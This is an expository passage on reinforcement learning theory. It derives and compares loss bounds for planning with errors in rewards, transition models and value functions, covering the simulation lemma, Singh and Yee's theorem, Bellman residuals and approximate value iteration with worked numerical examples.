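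This guarantee requires a large α at long horizons. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, α must be 5 to keep the share below 10 per cent. Choosing between two actions with equal probability then earns a bonus of about 3.5 per step, while the reward itself is at most 1. The policy is stable largely because the reward has little influence on it. A smaller α may work well in a particular problem, but the bound does not guarantee it.

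### Rare disasters and the unit of reward

A uniform error bound allows the same error at every state-action pair, even when a task needs rewards of very different sizes. In the Atari game Pitfall, according to *Go-Explore* (2019), penalties can be as small as 1 point, while treasures are worth between 2,000 and 5,000. An error of 1 point is at most 0.05 per cent of a treasure's value, but it can erase a 1-point penalty.

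Programmers have often clipped rewards in Atari games to between −1 and 1, which makes learning easier. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that the agent then maximises how often it is rewarded instead of how much. In Pitfall, clipping made learning nearly impossible, because avoiding a small penalty became as important as finding a treasure. Dividing all rewards by a constant instead kept their proportions, and learning succeeded.

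Driving has the opposite pattern, with small everyday rewards and a rare disaster. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, staying parked 0 and a crash −C. Driving is then better than staying parked only if the probability of a crash is below 1/(C+1). If people accept at most one crash in a million trips, C must be about a million.

Published reward functions fall far short of this. Knox and colleagues tested nine from research on self-driving cars, including one designed for a racing game. Seven ranked a trip that ends in a crash halfway above staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, a driver would be acceptable despite crashing 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a collision penalty set by hand is often hard to interpret and depends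 heavily on the size of the other rewards.

Now suppose that C is a million and that R̂ is within 1 of the truth for every outcome. This error is a millionth of the range, but R̂ could still give 1 for staying parked and 0 for a completed trip, and then the car would never leave. If we treat each trip as one scored decision, the bound on the loss is 2, which is more than a completed trip is worth. The bound does limit the risk of a crash. Staying parked is worth 0, so the best policy is worth at least 0. A policy within 2 of the best is therefore worth at least −2, and its crash probability is at most about 3 in a million.

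Hardly anyone could set the penalty for a crash to within one part in a million. If R̂ makes it 10 per cent too small, with −900,000 instead of −1,000,000, the uniform error is 100,000 and the bound on the loss is 200,000, which is useless. The actual loss is tiny if the other rewards are right. An agent that optimises R̂ drives only if the crash probability is at most 1 in 900,001, and otherwise stays parked. An error of 100,000 in an event that rare changes the expected reward by at most about 0.11, so the agent loses no more than about a ninth of the reward for one trip. An error of only 1 in the everyday rewards can do more harm, because it can keep the car parked for good.

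## Errors in the transition model: the simulation lemma

The bounds so far apply when the planner uses the exact transition probabilities P. Often it has to estimate these too, and then it plans with an estimate P̂ instead.

Suppose the workshop's owner knows the true rewards but believes that a hard run leaves the machine worn with probability 0.3, when the true probability is 0.5. Under this belief, the value of hard running from the sound state is 120.7, so the owner chooses it over gentle running, which is worth 110. The true value of hard running is 99, so the owner loses 11, the same loss as when R̂ overrated the reward of a hard run by 4.

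The standard result on errors in the transition model is the simulation lemma, which bounds how much a fixed policy's value can differ between the true MDP and an estimated one.

### Kearns and Singh's lemma

The lemma dates from 1998. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), the journal version of the 1998 paper, used it to solve an exploration problem. A learner starts in an unknown MDP and must find a nearly optimal policy within a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states N and the horizon.

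Their algorithm, E³ ("Explicit Explore or Exploit"), counts a state as known once the learner has tried every action there often enough. It then builds a model of the known states and merges all the others into a single absorbing state. In this model it computes one plan that maximises reward and another that maximises the probability of reaching the absorbing state. Kearns and Singh prove that either the first plan is nearly optimal in the real MDP, or the second has a good chance of reaching an unknown state. Every visit to an unknown state adds data, so exploration must eventually end.

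The algorithm chooses its policy after estimating the model, so the model has to predict the return of every policy accurately, not just that of one fixed in advance. Kearns and Singh call a model an α-approximation if every expected reward and transition probability is within α of the truth. Let N be the number of states, T the number of steps considered, G the largest possible return over T steps and τ the desired accuracy. By the simulation lemma, if α is of order (τ/(NTG))², no policy's value differs by more than τ between the model and the true MDP. With discounting, T has to cover a few effective horizons, which is about 460 steps for γ = 0.99, rewards up to 1 and τ = 1.

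The proof follows one policy for T steps. A transition is rare if its true probability is at most some small number β. The rare transitions from any state have a total probability of at most βN, so a run includes one within T steps with probability at most βNT. Such runs contribute little to the value, whatever their rewards. In all other runs, every transition has a probability above β, so an error of at most α multiplies it by a factor between 1 − α/β and 1 + α/β. Over T steps, the probability of the whole path is therefore multiplied by a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. Each of the T rewards along a path is also off by at most α, which adds an error of at most Tα.

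A small β makes the runs with rare transitions negligible, but it also makes α/β large. Kearns and Singh balance the two by setting β = √α, which is why the requirement on α contains a square. For the rewards alone, an α of order τ/T would be enough. Because the transitions impose a stricter requirement, the number of times the learner must try each action grows with the fourth power of NTG/τ, so halving τ takes 16 times as many tries.

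### The modern form

As Lobel and Parr note, later authors replaced the limit on each single probability with a limit on the whole distribution over next states. Let ε_T be the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of

Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|, with the sum over next states s′.

Half of this sum is the share of probability that P̂ assigns to the wrong next states, so ε_T is at most 2. In the workshop example it is 0.4. Write ε_R for the uniform error in the reward, and V̂^π for the value of π when R̂ and P̂ replace R and P. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy and every state

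|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

Researchers still rely on this version. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), for example, uses it as a standard lemma.

The proof subtracts one Bellman equation from the other. For a policy with one fixed action per state, with all rewards and probabilities taken at that action,

V^π(s) − V̂^π(s) = (R − R̂) + γ Σ (P − P̂) V^π(s′) + γ Σ P̂ (V^π(s′) − V̂^π(s′)).

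Let Δ be the largest absolute difference between V^π and V̂^π over all states. The reward term is at most ε_R, and the last term is at most γΔ. In the middle term, the differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from V^π changes nothing. Since V^π lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than 1/(2(1−γ)), and the middle term is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). Therefore

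Δ ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γΔ,

and solving for Δ gives the lemma.

The middle term shows why transition errors carry a second horizon factor. A reward error changes the reward at one step, whereas a transition error puts the system in a wrong state, which can change every later reward, by up to 1/(1−γ) in total. Both kinds of error can recur at each step, which multiplies their effects by 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 contributes 1 to the bound, while ε_T = 0.02, which means that one per cent of the probability is assigned to the wrong next states, contributes 99.

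The second factor applies in full only when reaching the wrong next state can lose a whole lifetime of reward. In the workshop, the loss is far smaller. With rewards up to 18, the lemma's bound on the error in the value of hard running is 324, although no policy could earn more than 180. The actual error is 21.7, because a worn machine is worth only 18 less than a sound one under this policy.

*A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) links the squared horizon to many algorithms' practice of simulating only short runs in a learned model, often of fewer than 10 steps. For undiscounted runs of H steps, Lobel and Parr give the corresponding bound ε_R H + ε_T H(H−1)/4. With exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the bound is 0.45 out of a possible 10 for 10-step runs and 49.5 out of a possible 100 for 100-step runs.

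### The exact bound

The recursion overstates the damage because it adds a new error of ε_T at every step, even after the true and predicted distributions are as far apart as they can be. With ε_T = 0.02, the errors add up to 2, the maximum distance, after 100 steps, but the recursion keeps adding more.

Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over states of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the absolute differences between two distributions add up to x, their overlap is 1 − x/2. At each step at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the existing overlap survives, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t. Within the overlap, the expected reward is off by at most ε_R. Outside it, the error can be as large as 1. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

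1 − (1 − ε_R)(1 − ε_T/2)^t.

Multiplying by γ^t and summing over t gives

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)).

An example with two states reaches this bound. Under the true MDP, state 1 gives a reward of 1, state 2 gives a reward of 0, and the system never leaves its current state. Under the model, state 1 gives a reward of 1 − ε_R and moves to state 2 with probability ε_T/2. The true value of state 1 is 1/(1−γ), and its value under the model is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2)). The transition error acts like an extra chance of stopping at each step, which lowers the effective discount factor to γ(1−ε_T/2). For γ = 0.99 and ε_T = 0.02, this factor is 0.9801, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about 50.

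The table compares the two bounds for γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.01, where values range from 0 to 100.

| Transition error ε_T | Classical bound | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 10.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 50.3 |
| 0.2 | 991 | 90.9 |

At ε_T = 0.02 the classical bound equals the whole range of values, so it is uninformative, while the exact bound is about half the range. When there is no transition error the two bounds agree, so the classical lemma was already exact for reward errors. The classical bound is also accurate for very small transition errors, because it is the linear approximation of the exact bound near zero.

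### The loss from planning in a wrong model

The lemma bounds the error in the predicted value of a single policy. The same argument as for reward errors then shows that using the policy π̂ that is optimal in the model loses at most twice that bound in value.

Mastin and Jaillet had found this limit for transition errors in 2012. In *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes*, they work backwards from the last step and track how the errors grow. With k = ε_T/2 and rewards between 0 and 1, they obtain

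loss ≤ 2γk / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−k))),

which is exactly twice Lobel and Parr's bound with ε_R = 0.

They also show that the factor 2 is necessary for undiscounted runs of up to (1−k)/k steps. In their example, the planner chooses between two paths at the start. At each step along the good path, there is a probability k of reaching the best possible outcome, but the model assigns that probability to the worst outcome instead. Along the bad path, the model makes the opposite mistake. The two paths then look equally good, so a tiny immediate bonus on the bad path leads the planner to choose it.

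Doubling the bound cancels much of the improvement from the exact analysis. For γ = 0.99, ε_R = 0.01 and ε_T = 0.02, twice the exact bound is 100.5, slightly more than the full range of values. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 with exact rewards, k must be below about 0.0005, which means P̂ can misplace no more than one part in 1,900 of the probability at any state-action pair. With exact transitions, a reward error of up to 0.05 meets the same guarantee.

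A planner can lose value even when its model predicts the optimal value correctly. If the model swaps the consequences of the best and worst actions in a state, the optimal value there stays the same, but the planner takes the worst action. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) therefore rank agreement on optimal values as the weakest of several standards for a simulator, and ask instead that it predict the value of every policy of interest.

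### Planning with a shorter horizon

If errors in the model compound over time, a planner might do better by looking less far ahead. It can plan with a discount factor γ̂ below the true γ, though the resulting policy is still evaluated under γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that planning with the lower discount factor can produce a better policy even when computing time is not a concern.

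They explain the effect as a form of overfitting. For fixed rewards, the candidate policies are those that are optimal for some set of transition probabilities. At γ̂ = 0 there is only one candidate, provided that each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. As γ̂ rises, no policy leaves the set of candidates, and the set eventually contains almost all policies. With 10 states and 2 actions, it grows from 1 policy to at least 256 of the 1,024. The more candidates there are, the more easily noise in the data can make a bad one look best.

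Their bound on the loss has one term for the bias from ignoring the distant future, which vanishes as γ̂ approaches γ, and another for the estimation error, which grows with γ̂ and shrinks with more data. They tested the prediction on random MDPs with 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.99. In one set of runs, the planner used the exact rewards and transitions estimated from 2 to 20 samples per state-action pair. As γ̂ rose, the true loss fell and then rose, and the best γ̂ was higher with more samples.

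A similar bound for reward errors leads to the opposite advice. Let the true rewards lie between 0 and B, and write H = 1/(1−γ) and Ĥ = 1/(1−γ̂) for the two effective horizons. Changing the discount factor from γ to γ̂ lowers the value of any policy by an amount between 0 and B(H − Ĥ). The truly best policy therefore loses at most B(H − Ĥ) in this change. Under γ̂, the reward-only theorem puts π̂ within 2ε_R Ĥ of the best policy. Changing back to γ can only raise the value of π̂. Altogether,

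loss ≤ B(H − Ĥ) + 2ε_R Ĥ = BH − (B − 2ε_R)Ĥ.

If 2ε_R is less than B, this bound falls as Ĥ grows, so it is lowest at the full horizon, where it equals the usual 2ε_R H. Shortening the horizon lowers the bound only if 2ε_R exceeds B, but then the bound is uninformative because at every horizon it is larger than BH, the greatest possible loss.

For transition errors, twice the exact simulation bound at γ̂ replaces the term 2ε_R Ĥ. With B = 1, γ = 0.99, exact rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the bound on the loss is 99.5 at the full horizon of 100 steps and falls to a minimum of 82 at about 42 steps. With exact transitions and ε_R = 0.01, shortening the horizon from 100 to 42 steps raises the bound from 2 to 59. Going by these bounds, the benefit of a shorter horizon comes entirely from errors in the transitions.

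Particular problems can behave differently. If R̂ contains a large false reward in the distant future, a planner with a short horizon will ignore it. In the workshop, a shorter horizon helps against neither kind of error, because it also favours running the machine hard. Even with a perfect model, an owner who planned with γ̂ below 0.78 would do so and lose 11.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, criticise the 2015 bounds as loose because they ignore the structure of the MDP. Their bound depends on how much the optimal value varies between states and on how much the transitions differ where the compared policies choose different actions. If actions do not influence the next state, a short horizon introduces no bias, and a planner can maximise the immediate reward alone. Their bound is tighter than the earlier one only when the model is accurate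 enough. Computing it requires the true MDP, so it is mainly useful for judging which problems suit a short horizon.

### Alternatives to the largest error

In all these bounds, a single badly estimated state-action pair can make the guarantee useless. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, call the sup norm "a rather unforgiving metric" for learned models. The largest error shrinks slowly as data accumulate when there are many states, the data cover them unevenly, and no structure such as smoothness links one state to another. Luo and colleagues add that the largest error is hard to measure in practice.

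A model can have large errors and still lead to a good policy, because planning uses P̂ only to average future values. Let V̂⋆ be the optimal value function of the model, and define an adjusted reward

R̃(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ (P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) V̂⋆(s′).

With the true transitions and the reward R̃, V̂⋆ still satisfies the Bellman equation and π̂ is still optimal. This turns the transition error into a reward error, and the reward-only theorem gives

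loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × the largest absolute difference between R̃ and R.

The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) prove the same bound by comparing the Bellman equations of the two MDPs. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári trace the version with exact rewards to a 1978 paper by Ward Whitt. They think its main implication is often overlooked, which is that the model has to give the right averages for only one function, its own V̂⋆. Since V̂⋆ is known, the planner can estimate the size of the error from data.

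In the workshop, the owner's belief about hard runs is equivalent to overrating their reward by 3.95. The loss is therefore at most 79, while doubling the classical simulation lemma's bound gives 648.

This approach also helps when a model is wrong everywhere but only slightly. Suppose a shop sells exactly ten items a day and its model predicts eleven. The true and predicted stock levels never coincide, so ε_T is 2, its maximum. But if a difference of one item in stock changes the value by at most L, the adjusted reward is off by at most γL. *Model approximation* extends this to random demand using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

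Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also replace the sup norm. One of their bounds divides the error in each state by a weight, so errors count for less in states with large weights, which policies should rarely visit. There must be some β below 1 such that, for every action, γ times the expected weight of the next state is at most β times the weight of the current state. The factor 1/(1−β) then replaces the effective horizon.

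Another of their bounds uses average errors, multiplied by a concentrability coefficient. This coefficient measures how much the chosen policy can magnify errors that are small on average under the data distribution, and it can be infinite. Their bound for factored linear models, which compress the value function into a small set of numbers before predicting with it, avoids the coefficient. It contains an average error over the original states, plus the effective horizon times the largest error over the compressed set. A learning algorithm can control this largest error more easily because the compressed set is much smaller than the original state space.

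Luo and colleagues describe a version of the simulation lemma that averages the model's error over the data. This version adds a second term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data, and both terms grow with the square of the effective horizon. The second term matters because planning favours behaviour whose value the model overestimates. Dann and colleagues point out that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can then visit repeatedly.

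They propose to train the model against an opponent that looks for the policy whose value the model predicts worst. Finding that policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is an estimate of the model's error at each step. In their experiments on continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction errors by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered most for planning.

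## Errors in the value function

A planner with the exact rewards R and transitions P can still choose badly if the problem is too large for it to compute the optimal values V⋆. It then has to use an approximation V̂, such as the output of a neural network. A greedy planner looks one step ahead using R and P, and uses V̂ to estimate the value of everything after that.

Suppose the workshop's owner values a sound machine at 107.7 and a worn one at 92.3, when the true optimal values are 110 and 90. Running a sound machine gently then appears to be worth 11 + 0.9 × 107.7 = 107.93, and running it hard appears to be worth 18 + 0.9 × 100 = 108. The owner therefore runs it hard and loses 11, the same loss as with the wrong reward or the wrong transition model.

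### Singh and Yee's theorem

Let α be the largest absolute difference between V̂ and V⋆ in any state, which is 2.3 in this example. Singh and Yee proved that a policy π̂ that is greedy with respect to V̂ satisfies

V⋆(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γα/(1−γ) from every state s.

The proof looks at the state z where the loss is largest. Call that loss L, and let a⋆ be an optimal action in z and â the greedy one. Under V̂, the action â looks at least as good as a⋆:

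R(z, a⋆) + γ Σ P(s′ | z, a⋆) V̂(s′) ≤ R(z, â) + γ Σ P(s′ | z, â) V̂(s′).

Replacing V̂ by V⋆ changes each side by at most γα, so Q⋆(z, a⋆) exceeds Q⋆(z, â) by at most 2γα. This difference is the value lost by making one greedy choice in z and acting optimally afterwards. The planner instead continues with the greedy policy, which loses at most L from the next state, discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2γα + γL, and solving for L gives the theorem.

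Bertsekas's 1987 textbook gave the bound 2α/(1−γ), without the factor γ in the numerator. That factor arises because V̂ affects only the future part of the lookahead, which the planner discounts. Including it lowers the bound by 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 and by half at γ = 0.5.

No smaller bound holds for every MDP. Suppose an agent can stay in a state and receive −2γα at each step, or leave for an absorbing state where all rewards are 0. Leaving is optimal, and both states have an optimal value of 0. If V̂ is α for the first state and −α for the absorbing state, staying and leaving both appear worth −γα. A planner that breaks the tie by staying will stay at every step and lose exactly 2γα/(1−γ).

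In the workshop the bound is 41.4 and the loss is 11. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reports a much wider gap for an engine, at low or high mileage, that its owner can keep or replace. There γ = 0.9 and V̂ is the value of choosing at random, which is too low by 4.01 at low mileage and 3.49 at high mileage. The bound is 72.1, but the greedy policy loses 2.31.

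Most of that slack comes from an error the two states share. Adding a constant to V̂ raises the apparent value of every action by the same amount, so it doesn't change the greedy policy. The planner can therefore subtract the midpoint of the errors from V̂ before applying the theorem. This replaces 2α with the span of V̂ − V⋆, which is its largest value minus its smallest. For the engine, the span is 0.52, and the bound falls from 72.1 to 4.7.

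### Approximate rewards and action-values

Singh and Yee extended the theorem to a planner whose immediate rewards are also wrong, by at most ε. Each side of the comparison between a⋆ and â can then be off by γα + ε, so the loss is at most

(2γα + 2ε)/(1−γ).

Their other corollary covers Q-learning, which learns action-values directly and needs neither R nor P to choose an action. If Q̂ is within α of Q⋆ at every state-action pair, the greedy policy loses at most 2α/(1−γ). The numerator no longer has a factor of γ because Q̂ includes the immediate reward as well as future rewards, so its errors can affect both.

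With many actions, finding the greedy one can be difficult. The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) show that if the planner chooses an action whose estimated value is within η of the highest in each state, the bound rises by η/(1−γ), because this shortfall can recur at every step.

*The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis to planners that guard against the worst outcome instead of maximising the average.

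### The Bellman residual

As Singh and Yee acknowledge, a planner cannot compute α in practice, because that requires V⋆, the function it is trying to approximate. It can instead check how nearly V̂ satisfies the Bellman equation. Let U be the result of one step of lookahead:

U(s) = max [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) ], with the maximum over actions a.

The Bellman residual in state s is U(s) − V̂(s). Let δ be its largest absolute value. Only V⋆ has a residual of zero in every state.

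The residual limits the value error. Applying the same lookahead to V⋆ returns V⋆, so U differs from V⋆ by at most γα. Since V̂ differs from U by at most δ, we have α ≤ γα + δ, and therefore α ≤ δ/(1−γ). Singh and Yee credit this step to Porteus's 1971 paper *Some Bounds for Discounted Sequential Decision Processes*. Substituting it into their theorem gives a bound that a planner can compute:

loss ≤ 2γδ/(1−γ)².

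The workshop's owner finds U = 108 for a sound machine and 90 for a worn one, so the residuals are 0.3 and −2.3. The bound on the loss is then 414, ten times the theorem's bound when α is known.

The second horizon factor is unnecessary. Petrik and Zilberstein (2011), in *Robust Approximate Bilinear Programming for Value Function Approximation*, state a better bound, which they attribute to Williams and Baird:

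loss ≤ 2δ/(1−γ).

In the workshop this is 46. The bound follows from the theorem on uniformly accurate rewards. Subtract the residual from the reward of every action in each state:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (U(s) − V̂(s)).

Under R′, one step of lookahead from V̂ returns V̂, so V̂ is the optimal value function for R′. R′ adjusts the reward of every action in a state by the same amount, so the greedy policy is optimal for R′. Since R′ is within δ of R everywhere, this policy loses at most 2δ/(1−γ) under R.

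Petrik and Zilberstein add that the bound halves if V̂ is at least as large as U in every state, since R′ is then never too low for any action. They also show that the loss from a starting state is exactly V⋆ − V̂ at that state plus 1/(1−γ) times the average of V̂ − U under the greedy policy's occupancy. From the workshop's sound state, the loss is 2.3 + 10 × (0.55 × (−0.3) + 0.45 × 2.3) = 11.

Choosing a V̂ with a smaller residual makes such bounds smaller. When V̂ has to come from a limited class of functions, finding the one with the smallest residual is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

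In some smooth problems, the loss shrinks much faster than these bounds imply. For continuous states and actions, *Taming "data-hungry" reinforcement learning?* (2024) proves that, under certain stability conditions and for estimates close enough to the optimum, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the residual, so halving the residual cuts the bound to a quarter. Roughly, this is because the value of an action is nearly flat around its maximum, so a slightly wrong action loses very little value.

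### From reward error to value error

These results suggest another way to bound the loss from a wrong reward. If R̂ is within ε of R everywhere, then its optimal action-values Q̂ are within ε/(1−γ) of Q⋆. Using this as α in the corollary for action-values gives

loss ≤ (2/(1−γ)) × ε/(1−γ) = 2ε/(1−γ)².

This bound is correct, but it is looser than the direct one by a factor of 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 it gives 200, while the direct bound gives 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so a bound of 200 guarantees nothing. The corollary for approximate rewards also gives 2ε/(1−γ)² when the value error is ε/(1−γ) and the reward error is ε.

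Bounding the loss through the error in Q̂ ignores the fact that Q̂ is the exact solution for an actual reward function. The corollary has to cover any Q̂ within α of the truth, including those with the most harmful errors. Suppose one state has a good action that pays 2 and a bad one that pays 0, and γ = 0.99. Then Q⋆ is 200 for the good action and 198 for the bad one. If Q̂ is 199 for both, it is off by only 1, but a planner that always breaks the tie in favour of the bad action earns 0 instead of 200.

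This Q̂ is also optimal for a reward function that gives 199 − 0.99 × 199 = 1.99 for either action. That reward is 0.01 too low for the good action and 1.99 too high for the bad one. A uniform reward error of 0.01 could produce a value error of the same size, but the reward error here is 199 times as large.

When R̂ is within 0.01 of R, errors in Q̂ can reach 1 only by accumulating over many steps. Much of this error is the same for every action in a state, because it comes from later rewards that the planner will collect whichever action it takes now. In the earlier one-state example, with true rewards of 1 and −1, R̂ = 0 and γ = 0.9, the optimal action-values are 10 and 8 and Q̂ is 0 for both. The errors are 10 and 8, but only the difference of 2 affects the choice. The corollary allows for a loss of 20 at every step, while the actual loss is 2.

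The Bellman residual keeps the information that the value error loses. At a state-action pair, the residual of Q̂ under the true reward is

R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q̂(s′, a′) − Q̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − R̂(s, a),

because Q̂ satisfies the Bellman equation for R̂. The largest residual is therefore the uniform error ε, and the residual bound gives 2ε/(1−γ), the same as the direct proof. In general, a value error of α can come from a reward error as small as (1−γ)α or as large as (1+γ)α.

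### Errors made afresh at each iteration

Most algorithms compute V̂ by repeated updates, and each update can introduce new errors. Value iteration, for example, starts from any function V₀ and repeatedly applies the one-step lookahead. If it fits an approximate function to each result, V_k equals the lookahead from V_{k−1} plus an error of at most ε in each state.

Each lookahead multiplies the existing distance from V⋆ by at most γ, and the fit then adds at most ε. The distance therefore settles at or below ε/(1−γ). By Singh and Yee's theorem, the loss of the greedy policy is eventually at most

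2γε/(1−γ)².

Policy iteration has the same limit. It repeatedly computes the value of the current policy and switches to the policy that is greedy with respect to that value. If each evaluation is off by up to ε, the new policy's loss is at most γ times the old loss plus 2γε/(1−γ), and applying this bound repeatedly leads to the formula above. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that approximate policy iteration can end up cycling among several policies, with no guarantee that any of them is good.

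For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01 the limit is 198. The squared horizon is necessary here, unlike in the detour from rewards to values. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, show that value iteration can reach this limit, using an example that Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis devised for policy iteration.

The example is a chain of states numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In every state above 1, the agent can move to the state numbered one lower for a reward of 0, or stay and receive a penalty. In state 1 it stays forever with reward 0, so moving is optimal in every other state and all optimal values are 0. The penalty for staying grows with the state number towards 2γε/(1−γ), which is 1.98 for the numbers above.

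Value iteration starts from the correct values. At iteration k, the new error is −ε in state k, +ε in state k+1 and 0 elsewhere. Both errors move up the chain by one state at each iteration, and the lookahead moves the earlier errors with them, so the errors accumulate. After many iterations, state k is underrated by almost ε/(1−γ) and state k+1 is overrated by the same amount. In state k+1, staying and moving then appear equally good. A planner that stays incurs a penalty of nearly 1.98 at every step, for a total of nearly 198.

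A fixed wrong reward cannot cause a loss this large. Value iteration with R̂ in place of R is a case of approximate value iteration, because each update is off by at most ε. But the chain example needs an error of +ε in state k at one iteration and −ε in the same state at the next. A fixed R̂ gives the same error at a state-action pair every time, so the values converge to the optimal values for R̂, and the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1−γ).

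### Cycling through recent policies

Scherrer and Lesner found that a planner can remove most of the extra loss by keeping its earlier policies. Value iteration produces a sequence of greedy policies, and the usual practice is to follow the last one for ever. They propose taking the first action from the latest policy, the next from the one before it, and so on through the last m policies before starting again. The loss is then eventually at most

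2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)).

The table gives this limit for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

| Policies in the cycle | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 198 |
| 10 | 20.7 |
| 100 | 3.1 |
| all policies so far | 1.98 |

A cycle about as long as the effective horizon achieves most of the improvement but requires storing that many policies. As the cycle grows to include all the policies, the bound approaches 2γε/(1−γ), slightly below the bound for a fixed wrong reward.

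In the chain, the latest policy makes the agent stay in one state. The previous policy makes it stay only in the next state down, so the agent moves on when it switches to that policy. It therefore incurs the penalty of 1.98 once instead of at every step.

Running approximate value iteration for k rounds is the same as exactly solving a k-step problem whose rewards are off by up to ε, with different errors at each step. The policy from the last round is optimal for the first step of that problem, the policy from the round before is optimal for the second step, and so on. Following the policies in this order is therefore optimal for rewards within ε of the true ones, and the argument for a fixed wrong reward applies, apart from a remainder that shrinks as k grows. The argument doesn't cover following the last policy at every step, because that policy was computed only for the first step.

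For value iteration, only the final output has to change. Policy iteration must also evaluate the cycling policy at each round, not just the latest policy. Lesner and Scherrer (2018), in *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies*, extend the result to a family of algorithms between the two and prove that the bound is exact. Their example modifies the chain so that staying sends the agent up by m−1 states. The agent then returns to the critical state just as the cycle reaches the harmful policy again.

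These results are surprising because every discounted MDP has an optimal policy that never changes over time, yet with approximate updates the guarantee is better for a changing policy, by up to a factor of the horizon. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2018) gives versions of the value-iteration bounds that replace 2ε with the span of the errors, so an error shared by all states in a round again adds nothing to the bound.

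All these limits assume the largest error at every iteration. A lemma by Rémi Munos, used in *Fitted Q-Iteration with Continuous Actions and Adaptive Data* (2026), gives a finer analysis by treating each error separately. An error made i iterations before the last has weight γ^i and counts only in states that certain sequences of policies reach. The lemma is also a starting point for bounds based on average errors.

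### The residual as a stand-in for value error

A learner can compute a residual but not a value error, so an obvious approach is to train V̂ or Q̂ to make the residual small. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found that the residual is a poor guide to accuracy in policy evaluation, where the aim is to predict the value of a given policy.

The Bellman residual can be much smaller than the value error because errors at successive state-action pairs can partly cancel. Up to sign, the residual at a pair equals the value error there minus γ times the expected value error at the next pair. If every value is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the residual is only 1. If each value is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the expected size of the residual is also 1. For this γ, an average residual of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from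 about 0.5 to 100.

This failure may be harmless for choosing actions, since adding 100 to every value leaves the greedy policy unchanged. The bound of 2δ/(1−γ) still holds, provided δ is the largest residual over all states and actions.

Missing data is a more serious problem. Suppose a dataset records a transition from one state to another but nothing after it. A learner can then assign the second state any value and set the first state's value to match, so the residual is zero on all the data no matter how wrong both values are.

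Rawat demonstrates this with the engine. The data cover three of the four state-action pairs and omit replacement at high mileage. If the learner overestimates the value of that pair by 10 and solves the Bellman equations for the other three, the residual on the data is zero, but its estimates for those three are too high by 7.4 to 9. The greedy policy happens to remain optimal. If the learner instead underestimates the missing pair by 10, the residual on the data is still zero, but the greedy policy never replaces the engine and loses 2.31 in value when starting from high mileage.

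Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in standard benchmark tasks. They compared three ways of training a value function on a million transitions collected by the policy under evaluation. Minimising the residual directly gave the smallest residuals, followed by an iterative method that fits each new estimate to targets computed from the previous one, and then by fitting the observed returns. But direct minimisation gave larger value errors than the iterative method. The mismatch between residuals and value errors was worse when a different policy had collected the data.

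Even measuring the residual is difficult when transitions are random. A learner usually sees only one next state per action, so the squared error on that sample includes noise from the transition. Suppose the workshop's owner has the exact optimal values, so the residual is zero. Running a sound machine hard is worth 108, but the sample gives 18 + 0.9 × 110 = 117 if the machine stays sound and 18 + 0.9 × 90 = 99 if it wears. The squared error is 81 in both cases, although the true residual is zero. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) describes this bias, and Jiang and Xie note that estimating the residual from data requires further assumptions. The bias disappears if transitions are deterministic or if the learner can draw two independent next states from the same state and action.

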